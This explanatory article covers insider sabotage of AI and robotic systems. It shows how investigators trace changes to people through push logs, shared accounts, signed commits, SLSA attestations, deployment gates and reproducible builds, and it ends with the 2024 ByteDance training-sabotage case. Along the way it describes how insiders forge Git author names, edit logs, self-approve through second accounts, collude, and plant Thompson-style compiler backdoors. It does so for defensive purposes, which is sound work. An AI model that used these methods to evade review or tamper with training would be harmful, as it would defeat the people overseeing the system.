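# Insider sabotage of AI and robotic systems: what provenance records show when accounts are shared and access is need-to-know

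## How a code change is traced to a person

Insider sabotage is deliberate damage to a system by someone with authorised access to it, such as an employee, an intern, a contractor, or a volunteer maintainer trusted to publish software. In an AI system, the target may be source code, training data, the standing instructions behind a chatbot, or the model weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. In a robot, it may be the control software that limits speed and force. The insider logs in with a valid password and edits a file that the job requires people to edit, so the sabotage can look very much like ordinary work in the records.

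Investigators need to identify the person who made the change, not only the account or device used, which is called attribution. They also need to know whether that person meant harm, because an engineer can delete a safety check by accident. For both, they depend on records that were set up beforehand. Audit logs are time-stamped lists of logins, commands and changes. Provenance records show where a piece of software or a model came from and what process produced it.

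Much of the published casework comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that began studying insiders with the US Secret Service in 2001. In *Insider Threats in the Software Development Lifecycle*, Trzeciak and Costa (2014) counted 159 American cases of sabotage and 301 of fraud in the Institute's database. The typical saboteur was a man who had left a technical job at the organisation and logged in remotely, outside working hours, with access he should no longer have had. Most of the cases the Institute describes concern ordinary business software, but AI and robotics developers leave similar records because they use the same kinds of version-control system and release code in much the same way.

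### From behaviour back to a person

An investigation usually begins with a malfunction, such as a robot arm that presses too hard or a training run that keeps failing. The machine runs an artefact, the finished file that a team releases or deploys. A build process made the artefact from source code. The source code changed through a commit, a recorded set of changes to files in a version-control system such as Git, which a reviewer may have approved. Investigators trace the commit to the credential (a password or key) used to submit it, then to the device it came from, and then to the person using that device. Each step has its own record and can go wrong in its own way.

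| Link | Record that supports it | How the link can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Person to device | Badge readers, cameras, the list of who holds which laptop | A colleague uses an unlocked machine or a borrowed badge |
| Device to credential | Login records with account, time and network address | Several people know the password, or an administrator logs in as someone else |
| Credential to commit | The server's push log | The log has expired, or a whole team uses the account |
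| Commit to review | Approvals in the code-review tool | Nobody had to approve, or the reviewer missed the point of the change |
| Review to build | The build log, with the exact commit that went in | The build machine used files that nobody reviewed |
| Build to deployed artefact | The release log, and a checksum computed from the file's contents | Someone replaced the file by hand on the running machine |
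| Artefact to behaviour | Telemetry, and tests of the old and new versions side by side | A worn part or a bad sensor produces the same symptom |

If each of the seven links in the chain is right 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain is right about 70% of the time (0.95 to the seventh power). Real links don't fail independently. For example, one administrator who controls both the login records and the push log can corrupt both.

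The link to the person is the hardest to establish, because software can record only what happens at a keyboard and somebody has to infer who was using it. The Institute's *Common Sense Guide*, a manual of insider cases and countermeasures, describes many cases in which this link failed. One employee waited until after hours, replaced the name plate on a co-worker's office with his own, and told the janitor he had no key. The janitor saw that his badge matched the name on the door and let him in, and he copied source code from the co-worker's computer. Another insider used a former contractor's badge to enter a network operations centre at night and sabotage the machines. The Register (2008) reports what may be the same case, in which a staff member stole a contractor's badge and took down an emergency-call look-up system to impress a new boss. Any log of those badges or computers would presumably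 have pointed to the wrong person. Cameras, by contrast, helped to identify and convict some of the insiders in the Institute's files.

In the most instructive case, a programmer at a telecommunications company was angry that there would be no bonuses. His project leader sat in an open cubicle and often left his computer logged in. The programmer used it to add two lines to the company's main product that would insert the letter "i" at random places in the data it transmitted. This was a logic bomb, code that does nothing until some condition sets it off. Six months later the programmer took another job, and six months after that the bomb went off. The behaviour could be traced correctly to the project leader's computer, but the company's version-control system had recorded the change under the project leader's name. The Institute doesn't explain how anyone identified the programmer.

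That case also shows why log retention matters, because a year passed between the change and the damage. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a large catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves the retention period for audit records to each organisation. A company that had chosen six months would have had the commit but no login records to compare it with.

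Later in the process, the usual problem is that changes are recorded but nobody acts on the records. A government agency tracked every change to its website but required no approval before publication, and a college intern, about to leave for the summer, published a joke that caused a scandal. A few organisations in the Institute's files had detailed logs of an insider's malicious changes but no routine for reading them. More incidents happened during maintenance than during first development. The Institute attributes this to controls weakening once a system is established, when teams review new modules but let small edits to old, stable ones through. In such a case, the log can still help attribute the change afterwards, but it does not stop the release.

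Administrators can also rewrite the evidence. The Software Engineering Institute warns that they can usually log in as other users, alter system logs and falsify audit reports. A few weeks before his employer was due to end the arrangement, one developer of e-commerce software logged in from home, deleted his own work and other people's, edited the logs to hide it, and changed the root password (the master password on a Unix machine). He then joined a conference call without mentioning any of this, and afterwards reported that he was having trouble logging in. To guard against this kind of sabotage, NIST suggests keeping audit records on physically separate systems, giving some privileged users read-only access to them, and requiring two people to approve a deletion. It also asks organisations to align time stamps across their logs to within a set tolerance. If the clocks on a badge reader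 and a code server differ by ten minutes, an investigator can easily conclude that the wrong person was in the room.

### Author names and push logs

The name on a suspicious commit is among the weakest evidence in the chain, though people tend to look at it first. Every Git commit names an author, who is supposed to have written the change, and a committer, who is supposed to have recorded it in the repository. Git takes both names from settings on the user's own computer, where anyone can type any name and email address, and it doesn't require a password. The dates on the commit are just as easy to set.

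Git was designed this way because it grew up around projects in which a maintainer applied patches that strangers had sent by email. The person who stored a change was often not the person who wrote it, and credit had to go to the writer. Git computes each commit's identifier from the commit's full contents, including the names, so nobody can alter the author of an existing commit without changing its identifier and those of all the commits that build on it. This protects the recorded name from later changes, whether or not it was accurate when the commit was created.

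The better record is the server's push log. A commit made on a laptop stays there until someone pushes it (uploads it to the shared repository), which requires a credential. The log records which account authenticated, when, and which commits arrived, usually with a network address. Commercial hosting services routinely keep such logs, though often for a limited time. A company that runs its own Git server may have none unless an administrator set one up. If a commit has B's name in the author field but A's account pushed it, the push log is the record to trust about who uploaded it, but it doesn't show who wrote it. A may have forged B's name, or B may have asked A to upload the work before a deadline.

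Some firms try to link each change to a person when it is committed. A practitioner in Dark Reading's *Taking Steps to Stop Software Sabotage* describes a workplace that logs every check-in and makes developers use a signing key, a cryptographic credential that ties the commit to whoever holds the key. He says developers cannot modify the logs, which may be true, but the people who run the logging system are much more likely to be able to. And if the signing key had been on an unlocked laptop, the telecommunications programmer's two lines would still have been signed in his project leader's name.

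### Shared accounts

A push log identifies the account that pushed a change. If only one person uses that account, this is nearly enough to attribute the change to them. A shared account is a login or key that several people use, so its records don't show which of them pushed the change. Teams end up with shared accounts for ordinary reasons, for instance because a machine accepts only one user name or because people didn't want to wait for the IT department.

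A case from the Software Engineering Institute shows what can happen when nobody can tell users apart. In their slides, Trzeciak and Costa wrote that a project leader was able to sabotage his own team's development project because actions could not be attributed to a single user. Costa (2022) repeated this almost word for word in *Insider Threats in the Software Development Lifecycle*. The *Common Sense Guide* gives a fuller account of what is almost certainly the same case. The man managed a software project, and his team was falling behind. He realised that the development environment offered no way to tie an action to one user, and he sabotaged the team's work repeatedly, which gave him an excuse each time for another missed deadline. The Institute calls his motive unique.

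The Institute never mentions a shared login, and its description would fit missing logs just as well. It also gives no employer, date or cost, and it doesn't explain how anyone established that the manager was responsible when the records could not single him out. He may have confessed, or somebody may have seen him. The case is therefore weak evidence about shared accounts in particular, but it supports the idea that an insider may notice the gap in attribution and act because of it. It also shows a problem for anyone planning an investigation, because the project manager is normally the first person a company would ask about sabotage inside a project.

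Sharing passwords has the same effect, and can be worse. In one of the Institute's fraud cases, members of a group openly shared their passwords to work faster. Two temporary data-entry clerks and a permanent employee used colleagues' more privileged accounts to change a vendor's name and address to those of a friend or relative, then issued a cheque and changed the details back. They took almost $70,000 in nearly five months, until an accountant noticed that there were too many cheques. Each account officially belonged to one person, so an investigator reading the logs could suspect an employee who had nothing to do with the fraud. With an account called "accounts-team", the investigator could at least tell from the name that several people use it.

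Former staff can also keep access through shared accounts, because when people leave, managers close their individual accounts and forget the shared ones. The Institute lists administrator and database accounts, contractor and vendor accounts, and in one case training accounts whose password nobody ever changed. The suspects for an action on a shared account therefore include everyone who has learned the password since it was last changed, which may be many more people than the current team. This is a serious practical problem because many saboteurs in the Institute's database were former staff.

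NIST does not forbid shared accounts. Its account management control, AC-2, lists them among the types an organisation may wish to prohibit because of the risk, and requires organisations that keep them to have a process for changing the password when someone leaves the group. An additional control, AC-2(9), urges caution because of the "lack of accountability" and permits only shared accounts that meet conditions the organisation sets, so its strictness depends on those conditions.

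IA-2, the control on identifying users, requires organisations to identify each user uniquely but exempts the authorised use of a group password without individual login, according to grokify's *IA*, an unofficial online copy of that part of the catalogue. For these shared accounts, IA-2(5), also in grokify's copy, requires each user to authenticate individually before getting access. In practice, an engineer logs in to a gateway under their own name, and the gateway opens the shared account. The investigator then has a log entry that ties a name to a session. But if three engineers were logged in at the time and the system behind the gateway recorded all their commands under one user name, the investigator can only narrow the suspects to those three, unless the organisation also recorded the sessions themselves.

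The strictest control, AU-10 (non-repudiation), requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for an individual, performed a given action, so that the person cannot later deny it. NIST mentions digital signatures and message receipts as ways to provide this evidence. A login shared by six people cannot meet this standard, because any of them could have performed the action. The less strict AU-3 lists what an audit record should contain: the type of event, its time and place, its source and outcome, and the identity of the individuals, subjects or objects involved. Under NIST's explanation, a user or process identifier can supply that identity. An entry reading "robot-dev, 21:40, success" could therefore arguably pass as a complete audit record under AU-3 without identifying a person. NIST's minor release of August 2025 lists no change to AC-2(9), IA-2(5) or AU-10.

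### What need-to-know access does

Need-to-know compartmentalisation limits each person's access to the code, data and documents that their task requires. This reduces the number of suspects, which a shared account would increase. If 4 people can access a file instead of 40, then before anyone looks at other evidence, each has a 25% chance of being the one who changed it, rather than 2.5%. An investigator can also talk to all 4 in a morning.

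The same restriction leaves at most 3 colleagues who can review a change to that file. If one is on holiday and another joined last month, only 1 can review it in practice. Many organisations rely on two-person review, a rule that a change takes effect only after a second authorised person has approved it, and here that person must be one of the 3. They are also the people best placed to explain afterwards whether the change made sense, but they are suspects too until the investigation ends. With only 4 people who have access, there may be nobody who both understands the file and can clearly be ruled out, whereas with 40 an investigator could find a knowledgeable engineer who was abroad that week.

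Collusion is also harder to prevent when few people can approve a change. NIST suggests rotating the people who give joint approval so that no pair gets too comfortable together, but 4 people can form only 6 different pairs, compared with 780 for 40 people. In its recent cases, the Software Engineering Institute found a second insider in almost a third of information thefts for money and in half of the cases where insiders altered information for money. The rates are probably lower for sabotage, since sabotage out of anger pays nobody, but the figures are still a reason not to treat a second approval as proof that a change was honest.

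A currency trader in the Institute's files had written much of the software his employer used to record and audit trades. He built obscure functions into it that hid $691 million of illegal trades over five years, and the auditors had almost no chance of detecting the trades from the system itself. When they did raise concerns, it had to be with a supervisor who managed both them and the trader, and who told them to stop in case the trader got frustrated and quit. The Institute reasonably uses the case to argue for separation of duties, but it also shows how much harm is possible when almost nobody except the author of the code is able to judge it.

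Access lists also often undercount the people who can open a file. System administrators can open every file in their domain unless the organisation encrypts it, so a compartment with 4 listed members and 2 administrators is open to 6 people. File permissions attach to accounts, so if a shared account can open a file, everyone who knows its password can too, whether or not their tasks require it.

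### The robot-dev account: an invented example

Six engineers, A to F, share an account called "robot-dev". One evening someone uses it to push a change that removes the force limit from a robot arm. The author field on the commit contains only "robot-dev". Without other evidence, the probability that any given engineer pushed the change is one in six.

The server's login record then shows that the session came from A's laptop. How much this matters depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. Say that if A made the change, the chance that it would come from A's laptop is 0.9 (A might have used a workstation in the lab). If some particular colleague made it, the chance of its coming from A's laptop is 0.02. Bayes' rule weighs each suspect's starting probability by the matching figure. The starting probabilities are all one sixth and cancel out, which leaves

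0.9 / (0.9 + 5 × 0.02) = 0.9 / 1.0 = 90%

for A and 2% for each of the others.

Now suppose that A often leaves the laptop unlocked at lunch and in the evening. A colleague could easily have used it, so 0.02 becomes 0.1, and A's probability falls:

0.9 / (0.9 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.9 / 1.4 = 64%

Both calculations use the same login record. They differ only in a fact about office habits, which no server stores and an investigator can learn only by asking. In the first calculation, the laptop evidence is 45 times as likely if A did it as if any one colleague did. In the second, it is only 9 times as likely. A manager who fired A based on the second figure would fire the wrong person more than one time in three.

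A further record can move the answer a long way. Suppose the session ran over the office network at 21:40, and the badge system shows that A left at 19:00 and did not return. If A made the change, such a badge record is unlikely, say 0.05, because A would have had to slip back in behind someone else. If a colleague was using A's laptop, it is quite likely, say 0.5, since the colleague would have waited for A to go. A's share is now 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, the five colleagues together have 5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and A comes out at 0.045 / 0.295, about 15%. Each colleague is at about 17%, so the investigator is roughly back where the evening started. (All these numbers are invented, and in a real case somebody would have to defend each of them. The calculation also assumes that nobody outside the six knew the password.)

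None of these percentages measures whether the change was malicious. Engineers remove force limits for ordinary reasons, such as testing an arm with a heavier load, then forget to restore them or merge the test settings into the live version by mistake. The laptop evidence gives the same 90% probability that A made the change whether it was a mistake or sabotage. If 1 in 20 such removals by an engineer like A were sabotage, the probability that A sabotaged the arm would be 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. The share should be higher for a colleague who had borrowed A's laptop in the evening, because that would be an unusual way to run a load test.

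Evidence about intent has to come from other records. Trzeciak and Costa recommend tracing each source change to an item in the team's issue tracker (its list of planned work and known faults) and having another party verify it. If someone other than A had opened an item that morning to have the limit removed for a load test, that would favour an innocent explanation. A missing item would be fairly weak evidence of sabotage in a team that often makes changes without opening one. Edited logs would be stronger evidence, as would a second removal of the limit after a colleague had restored it.

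## Signed commits, reviews and build attestations

In the robot-dev example, the investigator could name a likely engineer only by guessing how people treat their laptops. A software team can set up stronger records in advance. Engineers can sign their changes, a second person can approve them, a build service can sign a statement of what it built, and the machines that run the software can reject any build that lacks these records.

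### From a hash to a deployment gate

A hash is a short number computed from a file's contents. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the program on a robot has the same hash as the one in the release record, they are the same program.

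*Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains that Git's commit identifiers are also hashes. Most existing repositories still use an older hash function, SHA-1, and researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, an older list of attacks on software production, describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker makes a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, gets the harmless one reviewed, then submits the other. An insider is well placed to do this because the attacker has to write both files. Git now checks for the known ways of making such pairs, which makes the attack harder.

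Because a hash doesn't show who made a file, the author signs the hash with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone able to use the private key signed exactly this content. An engineer can still sign a commit that names a colleague as its author, so the checking software needs a list of who owns each key. Guix, a system for installing software, keeps such a list in its repository, and before an update it checks that an authorised developer signed each new commit.

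The next control is two-person review, which the server enforces by refusing to merge unapproved changes into the main branch. Each approval must apply to one exact version of the change, or the author could get a harmless version approved and then add the sabotage.

A build service then fetches the approved commit, builds an artefact from it on a machine that the developers don't control, and signs an attestation. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, distinguishes this from signing the file alone, which requires the signer and the checker to agree separately on the one thing the signature means, such as "we tested this". An attestation includes the claim explicitly, and its signature shows only who made the claim.

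Finally, a deployment gate checks the attestation against a written policy and blocks the artefact from running if they don't match. For a robot arm, the policy might require that the company's own build service built the program from a commit on the main branch. Without a gate, a team can use attestations to investigate sabotage but not to prevent it.

### The fields of a build attestation

The table shows an invented attestation for the robot arm's control program, with the main fields that SLSA defines.

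| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| subject | arm-controller.bin, with its SHA-256 hash | The artefact that came out |
| buildType | Standard firmware build | The template that the build followed |
| externalParameters | Repository "robot-arm", branch "main" | Everything the person requesting the build could set |
| resolvedDependencies | The exact commit, and the compiler with its hash | The inputs that the service fetched |
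| builder.id | The company's hosted build service | The platform that vouches for the statement |
| invocationId | Build 4417 | A number for finding the build's logs |
| startedOn, finishedOn | 22:02 and 22:09 | When the build ran |

SLSA has no standard field for who wrote or approved the code. The real attestations in Google Cloud's *Build Type* likewise list the repository, the hashes of the inputs and the build platform. To trace an artefact to a person, an investigator looks up the attestation's commit hash on the Git server, which holds the push log and the review record. SLSA lets companies add their own fields, and its example is one for whether the code was reviewed.

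The list of dependencies is only "best effort", even at the highest build level, so a build may have used a tool that isn't listed. The external parameters, however, must be complete at that level, because an engineer could otherwise influence the build through an unrecorded setting.

An accurate attestation can also describe a build that should not have been made. If an engineer builds the arm's software from a private experimental branch, the service will sign a correct statement naming that branch. The gate then has to check that the build came from the right branch.

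### What the SLSA levels require

SLSA 1.2, the current version, has separate levels for builds and source code. *Source* sets out the requirements for the source code levels.

| Level | Main requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | The build platform records how it made the artefact | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| Build 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs that record | Changes to the artefact after the build |
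| Build 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |
| Source 1 | The team uses version control | Confusion about which version is which |
| Source 2 | The server preserves the history and issues a record of who changed what and when | Erased or backdated changes |
| Source 3 | The server enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches without a break | Skipped tests and other checks |
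| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch | A lone insider |

Level 0 in either set provides no guarantees. The two sets are independent, so an artefact at Build 3 may come from code that only its author has seen. A program's levels don't apply to its dependencies.

Build 2 can help establish intent. According to SLSA, forging the record is trivial at Build 1, but at Build 2 it takes a deliberate attack, even if an easy one, which should deter employees who could lose their jobs. An engineer who had forged a signed build record would find it much harder to claim that the missing force limit was an oversight.

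The specification is less strict about identifying people. From Source 2 upwards, the server must record who changed each branch, but SLSA only recommends tying activity to authenticated identities, and it allows pseudonyms. SLSA once defined strong authentication as a method that identifies a specific person and resists stolen credentials, such as a hardware security key. The current text lets the organisation choose the method. A server that recorded every change under the account "robot-dev" might therefore pass at Source 2, although Source 4 requires two different people.

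SLSA lists the threats it doesn't address. Three concern review: two trusted people who collude, a malicious change that looks harmless, and a reviewer who approves without reading. It also doesn't cover flaws in the source-control software, or an insider who builds from a commit and then gets the commit deleted. The attestation would still contain the deleted commit's hash, which can verify a recovered copy but can't restore the code. The standard format for reporting source levels also has a gap, because its permitted values stop at level 3.

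### in-toto, Sigstore and gittuf

SLSA recommends the attestation format of in-toto, a framework that covers the whole sequence of steps from source code to release. The project's owner signs a document called a layout, which lists the steps, the keys allowed to perform each one, and the files each step should take in and produce. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the command they ran and the hashes of the files before and after. The checker then confirms that an allowed key signed each record and that the files leaving one step match the files entering the next.

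A layout can also set a threshold. If three build machines are allowed to perform the build step and the threshold is two, at least two of them must sign records with identical hashes. This prevents one compromised machine from getting a doctored program through by itself. But the threshold is a number of keys, so one person who controls two of the machines can meet it alone.

Sigstore addresses the problem of people losing private keys or storing them carelessly. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as work email, and the software creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to that account. The developer signs the artefact, the software records the signature in a public log called Rekor, and the private key can then be deleted. Anyone checking the signature years later can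 use the log to confirm that it was made while the certificate was valid.

People can add entries to the log but can't quietly remove them, so an engineer can watch it for signatures in her name that she didn't make. But if six people share a login, the certificate will contain only the shared address, which doesn't show who signed. A company working on a secret project might also not want the names of its staff and software in a public log. It can run a private log instead, but then its own administrators keep the evidence.

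gittuf addresses a gap in Git itself. Git can sign commits, but it doesn't sign the pointer that says which commit a branch is currently on. As *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains, a hostile server can move a branch back to an earlier commit, and the user receives a genuine, correctly signed commit that is simply not the latest one. On the robot arm, this could bring back an old version from before the team added the force limit, without anyone writing a line of malicious code.

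*Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) describes gittuf, a system designed so that users don't have to trust the hosting service. Each time a branch moves, gittuf adds a signed entry to a log inside the repository, and each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Its policies state which keys may change which branches, tags or files. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, the log also records when the repository's owners change the policies. Everyone with a copy of the repository can check all this, so an administrator at the hosting company can't rewrite the history without creating a mismatch with other people's copies.

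### Google's gate against a lone insider

Google runs most of its services on Borg, a system that assigns programs to machines. Google (2019) first described its deployment gate for Borg in December 2019. The current account, *Binary Authorization for Borg*, dates from May 2024. In it, the gate's aim is to stop an employee acting alone from reaching or affecting user data without authorisation and a justification. The account treats an outsider with a stolen password as the same risk.

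An engineer other than the author first has to approve the code. A locked-down system then builds the program and signs a record of its sources and build settings. When someone asks Borg to run the program as a particular service, Borg's central controller checks the request against that service's policy. If the program passes, the controller issues a cryptographic certificate, which the program needs to prove its identity to other services. A program that fails the check doesn't start, even if the person making the request has permission to deploy software.

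By default, the policy covers configuration as well as code. Otherwise, an engineer who can't change the arm's program might still sabotage the arm by starting the program with the force limit set to zero. The policies are also code, so changing one requires a review. Google keeps the readable source for at least 18 months, even for code that nobody submitted to the main repository.

Google lets developers override the gate in an emergency by giving a written justification. The system then logs a snapshot of the code and alerts both the central security team and the team that owns the service. An insider could still do damage this way, but it would be difficult to stay anonymous. Some services have opted out of the deployment check. For those, a process that runs at least once a day looks for programs that break their policy and notifies the owners.

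The exception that matters most for AI is machine-learning code. Google says iterative development of this code doesn't lend itself well to human review before deployment, and that it uses alternative controls, but it doesn't describe them. The paper also gives no figures on how often the gate has blocked anything, so it shows how such a control works but not how much sabotage it prevents.

### The robot-dev account with signatures

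Suppose the robot-dev account gets a signing key, and the team copies it to all six laptops. Someone signs and pushes the change that removes the force limit, and the build service attests to the new program. The records prove that somebody with the key signed this exact commit. If the hash of the program on the arm matches the attestation, they also show that the program was built from that commit and not swapped in by hand.

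The signatures still don't show which engineer made the change. All six could have used the key equally easily, so the probability that any one of them did it stays at one in six. Keeping the key on six laptops also makes it more likely to be stolen. If each laptop has a 2% chance of leaking the key, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. A rule that a second engineer must review each change can't be enforced either, because an engineer who pushes a change as robot-dev can also approve it as robot-dev.

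If each engineer now has a personal account and a hardware key, A signs the change with A's key, B approves it with B's key, and the gate checks both signatures. A hardware key is a small device that makes signatures without letting anyone copy its private key. To sign, the engineer enters a PIN and touches the device.

These records prove that A's signing device signed this exact commit, that B's device approved this exact version, and that the running program was built from it. They don't prove that A touched the device or wrote the code. Most of these devices have no screen, so malware on A's laptop could send the signing device a different commit from the one A thinks she is signing.

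The earlier calculation can be repeated with new invented numbers. If A made the change, say there is a 0.95 chance that the signature would come from A's device. If a particular colleague made it, the chance is 0.002, because the colleague would need both the device and the PIN. A's probability is then

0.95 / (0.95 + 5 × 0.002) = 0.95 / 0.96 = 99%

Some devices can be set to ask for the PIN once and not again until they are unplugged. If A leaves such a device in an unlocked laptop, a colleague can sign just by touching it, and 0.002 might become 0.05. A's probability then falls to 0.95 / 1.2, or 79%. Office habits still matter, but far less than with a login record alone.

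The larger gain may be that a second person, B, has looked at the change and can say what A claimed it was for. One of SLSA's optional controls preserves the review discussion and prevents anyone from editing it after the change is merged, and SLSA lists forensics among the benefits. The innocent explanation gains a lot of support if A wrote "temporary, for Thursday's load test" and there was a load test on Thursday, but loses nearly all its support if A described the change as a spelling correction.

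### Stolen keys, second accounts and collusion

A thief who copies a key from a laptop can make signatures indistinguishable from the owner's. Hardware keys prevent the copying, but someone who takes the device and knows the PIN can still use it. If a server also accepts personal access tokens, which work like passwords, a thief needs only a token to push a change. SLSA lists a ban on such tokens as an idea for a future version.

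When a team discovers that a signing key was stolen, it has to decide which of the key's past signatures to trust. A thief can backdate commits, so the team needs a log kept by somebody else, such as Rekor, to show which signatures existed before the theft.

One person with two accounts can satisfy a two-person rule by proposing a change from one and approving it from the other. SLSA makes the organisation responsible for preventing this, and warns that the second account is often a bot. If the robot-dev account stayed in use as a "build bot" after the engineers got personal accounts, any of the six could use it to approve their own work. SLSA is not entirely consistent about bots. Its list of threats says that two people should review even a bot's changes, but its source requirements let an organisation permanently exempt a trusted bot, provided no one person can influence it.

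Two colluding colleagues get past every control described so far, and SLSA doesn't claim otherwise. It suggests requiring more reviewers, or more senior ones, but notes that the returns diminish. A third approval makes collusion harder but also slows every honest change. The records still tie the sabotage to two accounts, and investigators can question the holders separately.

In an example SLSA gives, a repository administrator turns off the review requirement, pushes a change, and turns the requirement back on to hide what happened. Under SLSA's continuity rule, the branch should then count as having enforced the requirement only from a new commit onward. But the server reports whether the requirement was enforced, and the administrator may control the server. gittuf and Google both handle this better, because a policy change leaves a signed entry in gittuf and needs a colleague's approval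 at Google.

### How often reviewers notice security flaws

Review is the only one of these controls in which a person reads the code, so it matters how much reviewers miss. SLSA's list of real attacks includes one by a contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, who pushed a commit that redirected money to themselves. According to SLSA, two-person review "could have caught" it, which is probably right for such an obvious change.

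Experiments with subtler flaws are less encouraging. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to look for vulnerabilities in a small web application. None found all the confirmed vulnerabilities, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. These developers were looking specifically for security problems, which ordinary reviewers usually don't do.

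In *Less is More*, an online experiment with 150 participants (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), asking people to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability in the code they reviewed. Adding a security checklist didn't improve the results significantly. A team worried about sabotage could therefore benefit considerably from asking reviewers to look for it, which takes almost no effort.

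Neither experiment tested sabotage by a trusted colleague. In the closest test, researchers sent Linux kernel maintainers a handful of deliberately flawed patches. SLSA's *Threats overview* says that two-person review caught most but not all of them. The kernel's Technical Advisory Board, which investigated in 2021, concluded that the maintainers had rejected or ignored every faulty patch. Either way, there were too few patches to estimate a detection rate, and they came from strangers, whose code maintainers presumably read more carefully than a colleague's.

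An insider can also try more than once, because a well-made flaw looks like an ordinary mistake when caught. If reviewers catch 70% of such flaws and send them back without suspicion, an insider who tries three times has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one through. But the rejected attempts stay in the review records, and three apparent mistakes in the same safety check would be useful evidence of intent.

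### Compromised build machines

Everything so far assumes that the build machine does what its attestation describes. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders installed a program on the company's build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build, so reviewing the source code would not have revealed it.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the purest form of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into a program a computer can run. Thompson's idea was to change the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source, and compiling that clean source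 with the altered compiler would still produce a compiler that added the password to the login program.

This is close to the worst case for an investigator. The repository contains no malicious commit, so the push log can't identify a suspect. The attestation accurately records a clean commit and perhaps the compiler's hash, but the hash only identifies which compiler was used and doesn't show whether it had been tampered with.

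The usual defense against a compromised build machine is a reproducible build, in which the same inputs always give bit-for-bit identical output. The team can then build the same commit on several independent machines and compare the hashes. If an intruder controls one machine and changes its output, its hash will differ from the others, and the team knows which machine to investigate. Making a build reproducible takes work because ordinary builds often include the time or the folder name, or put files in an arbitrary order.

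Under SLSA, this kind of cross-checking is an optional way to meet the build requirements. The machines have to be independent, because an attacker could use a flaw in software they all run to compromise all of them. A company with secret code must either show it to outsiders or pay for several separate build systems of its own. If those systems share administrators, they offer little protection against an insider among them. Cross-checking also can't detect a malicious change in the source code, because every machine will include it in the build.

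Thompson's attack can also survive reproducible builds. If every machine uses the same corrupted compiler, they all produce the same backdoor and the hashes match. David A. Wheeler proposed a test called diverse double-compiling to detect this. A team compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated second compiler, uses the resulting program to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler's executable file. The two files should be identical if the build is reproducible and neither compiler is corrupted, so any difference needs explaining. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt the second compiler in a matching way.

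This kind of check rarely works for the training of a large AI model. Processors working in parallel add numbers in slightly different orders, and the rounding errors change the result, so two training runs usually end with different weights even if nobody tampered with either. Repeating the run could also cost millions of dollars. A developer can sign the finished weights, but the signature would be just as valid if someone had tampered with the training.

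## ByteDance 2024: the intern accused of sabotaging model training

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern whom it later accused of sabotaging his own team's training runs. Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, had worked in ByteDance's commercialisation technology team since 2021. In October 2026 he admitted interfering with another intern's training jobs but said he had never touched anyone else's, while five former colleagues accuse him of doing far more.

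### From failed runs to a court ruling

In 2024 Tian led a text-to-image project based on VAR, a method that generates a picture from coarse to fine. The project used more than 1,000 GPUs, processors used to train models. In April some of his colleagues started Goku, a video generator. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. It is an opinionated column on a Chinese business news site, and it draws heavily on the colleagues' statement. According to the column, the two projects began with about the same number of GPUs, but managers shifted GPUs towards Goku after a competitor released a video model in June.

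ByteDance says the sabotage took place in June and July. The public did not hear of it until Friday 18 October. Wu reported for the news site TechNode that a message spread on WeChat that day, claiming that an intern had damaged training on more than 8,000 GPUs and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. The next day, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had interfered with training but called the figures "seriously exaggerated".

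In late November a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted ByteDance's lawsuit against Tian. In December the VAR paper, with Tian as first author, won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The organisers said they judged only the science.

According to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), the court has since ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's other claims, including its demand for a public apology. He also lost his wages for the whole internship. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026.

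The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) gave $10 million in damages as a fact, but the article attributes the figure to social media posts. ByteDance didn't publish a figure in October, but it later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. At an assumed price of $1.50 per GPU per hour, that sum would rent 1,000 GPUs for about a month (1,000 × 24 × 30 × $1.50 = $1.08 million), which is believable for a project of this size. It is still a plaintiff's figure, and the court awarded a sixteenth of it.

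### What the company, the colleagues and Tian say

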